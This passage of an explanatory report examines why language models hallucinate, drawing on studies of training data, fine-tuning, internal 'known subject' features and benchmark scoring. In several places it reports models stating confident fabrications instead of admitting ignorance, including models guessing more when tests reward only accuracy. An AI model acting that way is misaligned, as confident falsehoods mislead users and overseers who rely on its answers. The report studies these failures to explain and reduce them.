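Most of the searches also used substitutes for the real training text. Of the models tested, only OLMo had a public training corpus, and it contained 28 of the 73 names that OLMo invented. The researchers searched C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The developers probably trained on much more text than these collections contain, so the true share of matches could be higher. But a match doesn't prove that the model copied the name, because it could have put together a likely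 name by itself.

In the senator task, researchers asked models whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer was always no, but models often named a senator anyway and gave the wrong college for that person. For the Llama models, C4 commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the senator's correct college. False or missing text is therefore a poor explanation for these errors.

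For the historical meetings, the researchers paired people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and asked the models about their "famous meeting". They examined 100 invented meetings from each of three models. The question introduced the false idea that the two had met, and since their names rarely appeared together in the corpus, the models were probably not repeating a story from it.

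Ravichander and colleagues used a different rule for each task to classify errors as Type B. An invented meeting counted if both names appeared in one document, while a senator's wrong college counted only if a document in a sample of ten supported the claim. The results therefore can't be combined into a single figure for the share of hallucinations that false text causes.

### Training on verified text

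If false text were the main cause of errors, training on verified text should be the best remedy. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this on three assistants, Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further) on biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

They prepared the training text as follows:

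1. They took passages from Wikipedia, or had the model write ten texts of its own about each subject.
2. They split the texts into separate claims and filtered them. An external filter kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. An internal filter kept those that a small classifier judged to be true from the numbers inside the model as it processed them.
3. They had another language model join the remaining claims into a new text. If none remained, they used an admission of ignorance instead.

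Longer answers tend to contain more errors, and the internal filter usually removed more claims than the external one, so the researchers also controlled for length. For each training example, they cut every version to the number of claims left in the version with the fewest. As a further control, they kept that many claims from the model's own text at random, whether true or false.

The models were tested on new subjects, and a claim counted as correct if Wikipedia supported it. The table gives the results for biographies, with the length and abstention rate of Mistral's answers in the last two columns.

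| Training text | Mistral correct | Gemma correct | Llama 2 correct | Claims per answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 42.6% | – | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own, external filter | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
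| Model's own, internal filter | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

(One result is missing because the classifier for Llama 2 rejected every claim from Wikipedia.)

Mistral's biographies were 54.9% correct when it used verified text from Wikipedia and 76.6% correct when it used its own text with the internal filter. Its answers were about equally long in both cases and it abstained at similar rates, so neither length nor abstention can explain the difference. Gemma and Llama 2, however, abstained about ten percentage points more often, which may account for some of their improvement.

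In the random control, training on claims kept at random worked about as well as training on Wikipedia for Mistral, and better for the other two models. This is even more surprising, since Mistral's biographies were only 29.6% correct before fine-tuning, so many of those claims were presumably false.

Fine-tuning on the model's own text with the internal filter gave the highest score in all nine combinations of model and subject. In two cases, fine-tuning on verified text was worse than no fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia's plot summaries lowered the share of correct claims from 47.4% to 25.8% for Llama 2 and from 28.7% to 21.4% for Gemma.

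Although the percentage of correct claims rose, the biographies gave readers fewer of them. Before fine-tuning, a typical Mistral biography contained about 19 correct claims out of 63. After the model was trained on its own filtered text, a typical biography contained about 8 out of 10 or 11. The method still needs some verified text, because the researchers trained the internal classifier on claims they had checked against Wikipedia.

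### True facts that a model does not know

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* suggests that verified text helps less because it contains facts unfamiliar to the model. Even an accurate biography of an obscure chemist trains a model to state details it did not learn in pretraining. The model may then guess details about other obscure people. In support of this, the internal filter generally helped most with subjects that appeared rarely in a public corpus, which served as a substitute for the models' own training text because the researchers did not have it.

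An earlier study by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in short answers, with models hallucinating more as the share of new facts in fine-tuning rose. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites that study and investigates the cause using 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study.

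The researchers first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about 2,000 of these people. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. In some versions, they replaced the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as universities, with questions about people the model had never encountered, but all the training answers were still correct.

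After this change, accuracy on the same attribute fell by more than half, even though the test covered only people the model had already learned about. Accuracy also fell on real questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It fell further when all the examples of an attribute were unfamiliar than when some were familiar.

Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the next prediction. After training on unfamiliar facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. This makes sense for the training examples, because a name doesn't help predict the answer if the model has learned nothing about the person. But the model then also gave less weight to the names of people it had already learned about.

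The drop in accuracy spread to other tasks more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Training a model on unfamiliar facts in one task reduced its accuracy by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

Two experiments support attention as a cause. When the researchers penalised changes in the output of the attention layers, accuracy fell less on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions. They also placed familiar facts at the end of fine-tuning. When these made up 20% of the examples, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well, so their order mattered. But the penalty did not always preserve attention to names, so attention may not be the whole explanation.

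### What fine-tuning cannot settle

These results do not mean that developers should leave false text in a pretraining corpus or remove obscure facts from it. Every fact is unfamiliar to a model at the start of pretraining, so the model has to learn from unfamiliar facts. Verified text that is harmful in a short fine-tuning run might be useful in pretraining, where the model may see the same facts many times in different words. The models in these experiments had also learned from large amounts of unverified text before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not erase what they had learned.

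Direct evidence about pretraining on text without false statements is limited. The theory shows that a calibrated model can make errors even if its corpus contains no false statements, but it doesn't establish how many errors the false statements in a real corpus add. Filtering experiments have mostly removed text because of its style or toxicity rather than its inaccuracy. Serrano and colleagues warn against using "garbage in, garbage out" to justify such filters, citing Gururangan and colleagues' finding that a quality filter's scores did not track accuracy.

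Checking trillions of words for false statements would be very expensive, but researchers could remove false statements about one subject, such as medical myths, and test the effect by pretraining a small model on the remaining text.

### Four causes and their remedies

Tracing an error to its cause is useful because different causes call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
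| The model copies false text | A broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck | Remove or correct the text before training |
| The model treats true text as representative | Most bananas are green | Add measured frequencies or descriptions of what is normal |
| The text is missing | Someone's unrecorded birthday | Find another source, or have the model abstain |
| The model fails to recall text it trained on | A senator's college | Let the model look it up or reason first, or train on more varied wordings |

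Removing false text is harder than searching for a known false sentence. Of the 15 answers in which Tian and Rizoiu's models mentioned arson arrests, only seven gave the figure from the Facebook posts. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu gave models the correct figure of 24 but described the charges as "arrests for arson". Claims that there had been arrests then appeared in 58.3% of the models' answers, compared with none when the text mentioned charges.

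Correcting a model after training may also be less effective than cleaning its text beforehand. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capitals and then on the true ones, it preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time. But when a simple program used the model's answers to yes-or-no questions to choose a country's capital from eight cities, the program was correct only 10.8% of the time, which is below chance. It was correct 88.4% of the time with a model that had never had the false training. The damage was much smaller when the original text had contained the true statements alongside the false ones.

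A fact-checker would not remove the sentences that make green bananas seem typical, because those sentences are true. Looking things up would help with the senator's college but not with a birthday that nobody recorded. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, and suggest that a model should express uncertainty when the source it searches lacks the answer. Their summarisation results also show that finding the right document is not always enough, since most errors in that task came from misreading an article in the prompt.

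## Why a missing fact produces a confident answer instead of an admission of ignorance

A gap in the training text can leave a model without a fact, but it doesn't explain why the model answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), although "I don't know" would have been a correct reply each time.

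A base model normally guesses when it lacks a fact. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Nearly every sentence that begins this way ends with a sport, so naming one is a good prediction even if nothing in the training text mentions Batkin.

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested models by having them complete lists about people who did not exist, such as 25 manga drawn by an invented artist. The Pythia base models never abstained. Fabricated items made up about 15% of the answers from models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. The smaller models fabricated less because they repeated themselves more often. A prompt that asks for 25 items encourages a model to fill the list, but models kept inventing items even after seeing examples of how to abstain.

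Post-training tries to replace such guesses with admissions of ignorance, and it only partly succeeds.

### How seldom people write that they don't know

Someone who reads a question on a forum and doesn't know the answer usually moves on. Suppose 1,000 people read a question. Of the 100 who know the answer, 10 reply, and of the 900 who don't, one writes "no idea". Then 90% of the readers don't know the answer, but only about 9% of the replies are admissions of ignorance.

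Those numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have counted real "I don't know" replies in a pretraining corpus. The closest measurement is in *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), which counted expressions of doubt and certainty in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The table gives its counts per million words.

| Expression | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
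| Doubt ("I think", "it could be") | 222 | 436 |
| Certainty ("I'm sure", "it must be") | 280 | 104 |

People who answer questions therefore express doubt more often than people who ask them. But these doubts accompany an answer, and the count leaves out everyone who stayed silent. About 70% of the expressions of doubt in answers were "I think", which people often use to correct someone politely. Words of certainty don't always express certainty either. Of 100 uses of "100%" that the researchers read, only three expressed complete certainty, and 44 were negated, as in "never be 100% accurate".

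Post-training may make models sound more certain. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) examined four public datasets of example conversations and found that in three, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, though many phrases were ambiguous. The paper also cites research on reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training to imitate human preferences. These models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores.

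The proof by Kalai and colleagues showed that adding admissions of ignorance to the corpus would not be enough. A person who writes "I don't know Zdan's birthday" is describing their own knowledge, not the model's. To abstain in the right places, a model needs some internal signal of what it has learned.

### How a familiar name can prevent abstention

Models do have signals of this kind, but some of the best-studied respond to names rather than to the fact in question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two details about it right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong.

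They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, each of which tends to become active for one kind of content. One feature was active almost only for known subjects, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only for unknown ones, such as the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers changed the strength of these features while an assistant version of the smaller model answered questions. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature made the model abstain almost every time, even when asked about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's influence made the model abstain much less often. When they strengthened the known-subject feature, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they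 tested.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, so post-training seems to have used an existing signal. The unknown-subject feature also reduced the attention that later parts of the model gave to the name. The model uses that attention to retrieve details, so the feature affects recall as well as whether the model declines to answer.

Anthropic's researchers described how such signals compete inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 article in their Transformer Circuits Thread. The process has three main steps:

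1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features, while a familiar one, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known subject" features.
3. The "known subject" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

Claude replied that it could find no record of a sports figure named Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated its "known subject" features, it instead named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

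This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but has not learned the detail that the user wants. Claude, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known subject" features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model abstained. It abstained without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

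If this account holds more widely, gaps are most likely to cause confident errors when they concern one detail about a well-known subject. A model may decline to answer questions about a person nobody has written about. But if hundreds of pages describe someone's career and none gives their birthday, the model may guess the date because the name is familiar.

However, the evidence for the full mechanism comes from a few prompts. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal strength, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not stop Claude from answering about Michael Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the explanation.

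### Abstaining because of a date

A more recent test suggests that some models decline to answer for reasons largely unrelated to what they have learned. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. Some were about events after the model's training cut-off, and others covered earlier material, including obscure facts that its training text probably contained.

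| Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off (296) | 140 | 0 | 156 |
| After the cut-off (488) | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model got more than half of the earlier questions wrong but never abstained on them. For example, it confidently named the wrong Best Actor winner at the 1968 Oscars. Nearly all the later questions mentioned a year, and Kazei concludes that the year triggered the abstentions, rather than any uncertainty about the answer. Post-training may have taught the model to admit ignorance when it sees a recent date.

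Kazei also tried to predict whether each model would abstain or give a wrong answer, using the numbers inside the model before it wrote its first word. These predictions were more accurate than predictions from the question alone by 7 percentage points for Qwen and 16 for a small Gemma model. For a small Llama model, the difference was too small to be reliable on these questions.

Changing the internal numbers could make all of Qwen's wrong answers start like abstentions, but only about a third continued that way, and in the rest the model went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to begin with the same words worked equally well. The opposite change turned most abstentions into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. The signal therefore seems to control how a response opens, not what the model can recall. These models had at most 3 billion parameters, and larger ones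 may work differently.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

Developers choose between models and training methods partly by their test scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that these scores encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday, which earns an average of 1/365 of a point, scores better than "I don't know".

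A test can change this by deducting *L* points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A deduction of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right. With a deduction of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting ignorance. Even under WildBench's instructions, an unhelpful but honest reply could score lower (3 or 4 out of 10) than a reply containing factual errors (5 or 6).

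Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how scoring by accuracy can reward guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When told that only correct answers counted and asked for its best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

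In February 2026 they tested four stronger models on the same questions, with and without a simple method for reducing errors. With the method, a model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results for prompts that did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are derived from the published scores.

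| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and one-third for Claude, which already abstained more often. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would not adopt it.

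The consistency check works because guesses tend to vary, whereas a model usually recalls a well-learned fact the same way each time. Two random guesses at a birthday would match only about once in 365 attempts. Many of the errors that remained were probably not random guesses, then. They may have come from false statements in the training text or from strong but mistaken associations, and the check is poorly suited to catching either.

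The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring rule stated in each prompt, which they call an open rubric. The table gives the average score per question.

| Model | No deduction | No deduction, with check | Deduction of 1 | Deduction of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
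| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Now the check improved every score, so developers would have a reason to use it. The gains in the "no deduction" column should be interpreted carefully, though. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers. That change probably explains much of the difference from the earlier result, in which the check lowered accuracy.

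Models nearly always abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty for errors, but they still answered too often. With deductions of 3 or 9 points per error and no check, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

This is good evidence that ordinary accuracy scores penalise a method that reduces errors. It is weaker evidence about why models guess, because the researchers did not train any models under different scoring rules. Base models already guess before anyone scores their answers, so scoring can explain only why post-training fails to stop the guessing. Reward models' bias towards confident answers could also explain that failure.

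### Training models to abstain

A developer can teach a model to abstain by finding questions it gets wrong and training it to decline them. According to Kazei, Meta did this for Llama 3, using questions that the model answered confidently but incorrectly. On two public sets of trivia questions, predictions of whether the small Llama model would answer correctly were 21 to 25 percentage points better when based on its internal state than when based on the question alone. The gain was much smaller for Qwen. Meta's training may help explain the difference, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

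*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how a newer open model was trained to admit ignorance on certain types of question. Its developers generated factual questions from public sources and picked out those that depend on a particular source or date, such as the calories in a product or a current statistic. In the training data, the answer to these questions is an admission of ignorance, while well-posed questions keep their factual answers. This should help a model recognise an unclear question, but it may help less with a clear question about a fact that the corpus omits. Qwen's reliance on dates also shows the risk of teaching abstention through surface cues.

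Reasoning before answering is not a reliable substitute for such training. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. The benchmark counts a response as an abstention if it admits ignorance or points out a problem with the question, but not if it answers directly without sufficient caveats.

Abstaining can be harder for a model with partial knowledge than for one with none. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that has learned no Māori can abstain when asked a question in Māori, but one that has learned a little must judge whether it has learned enough to answer. A model that abstains too readily also withholds correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions correctly by default, and 46% when the prompt asked it to guess.

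### How often current models guess

Kalai and colleagues note that error rates have fallen substantially since the early chatbots. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked ChatGPT to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

The most relevant figure for the effect of gaps is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right one. In the SimpleQA experiment without the check, Gemini 3 Pro did so almost always, GPT-5 and Grok 4 about nine times in ten, and Claude Opus 4.5 about half the time. Gemini, the least likely of the four to abstain in such cases, was also the most accurate.

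GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a similar pattern on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. According to the website Live in the Future, it answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest score at the time, but gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the rest, or a little under 39% of all questions. Neither test measures how often users see errors, because people ask many easier questions in everyday use. Developers have since released newer models.

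### What web search can supply

Search can help when someone has written the fact down but it is missing from the corpus, or when the model can't recall it. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented a different answer. A search would probably have found the Production Guild of Great Britain. Some models score close to 100% on SimpleQA, presumably with search, since Gemini 3 Pro scored only 71% in the experiment.

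Search is less useful for an unstated condition, because the model must first detect that something needs looking up. A cook in El Alto who asks how long to boil an egg will get better advice if the model searches for the effect of altitude, but a search for "hard-boiled egg" may return the usual ten minutes.

If nobody has recorded a person's birthday, search can't help, so the model has to abstain or the user has to ask the person. Ordinary factual tests can't cover this case, because graders need a recorded answer to check against. Researchers therefore use questions about invented people, such as Wilson Brown, for whom any specific answer is wrong. But an invented name is usually unfamiliar to the model, which makes abstaining easier. A harder test would use questions about unrecorded details of famous people, whose names can suppress the model's "can't answer" features.
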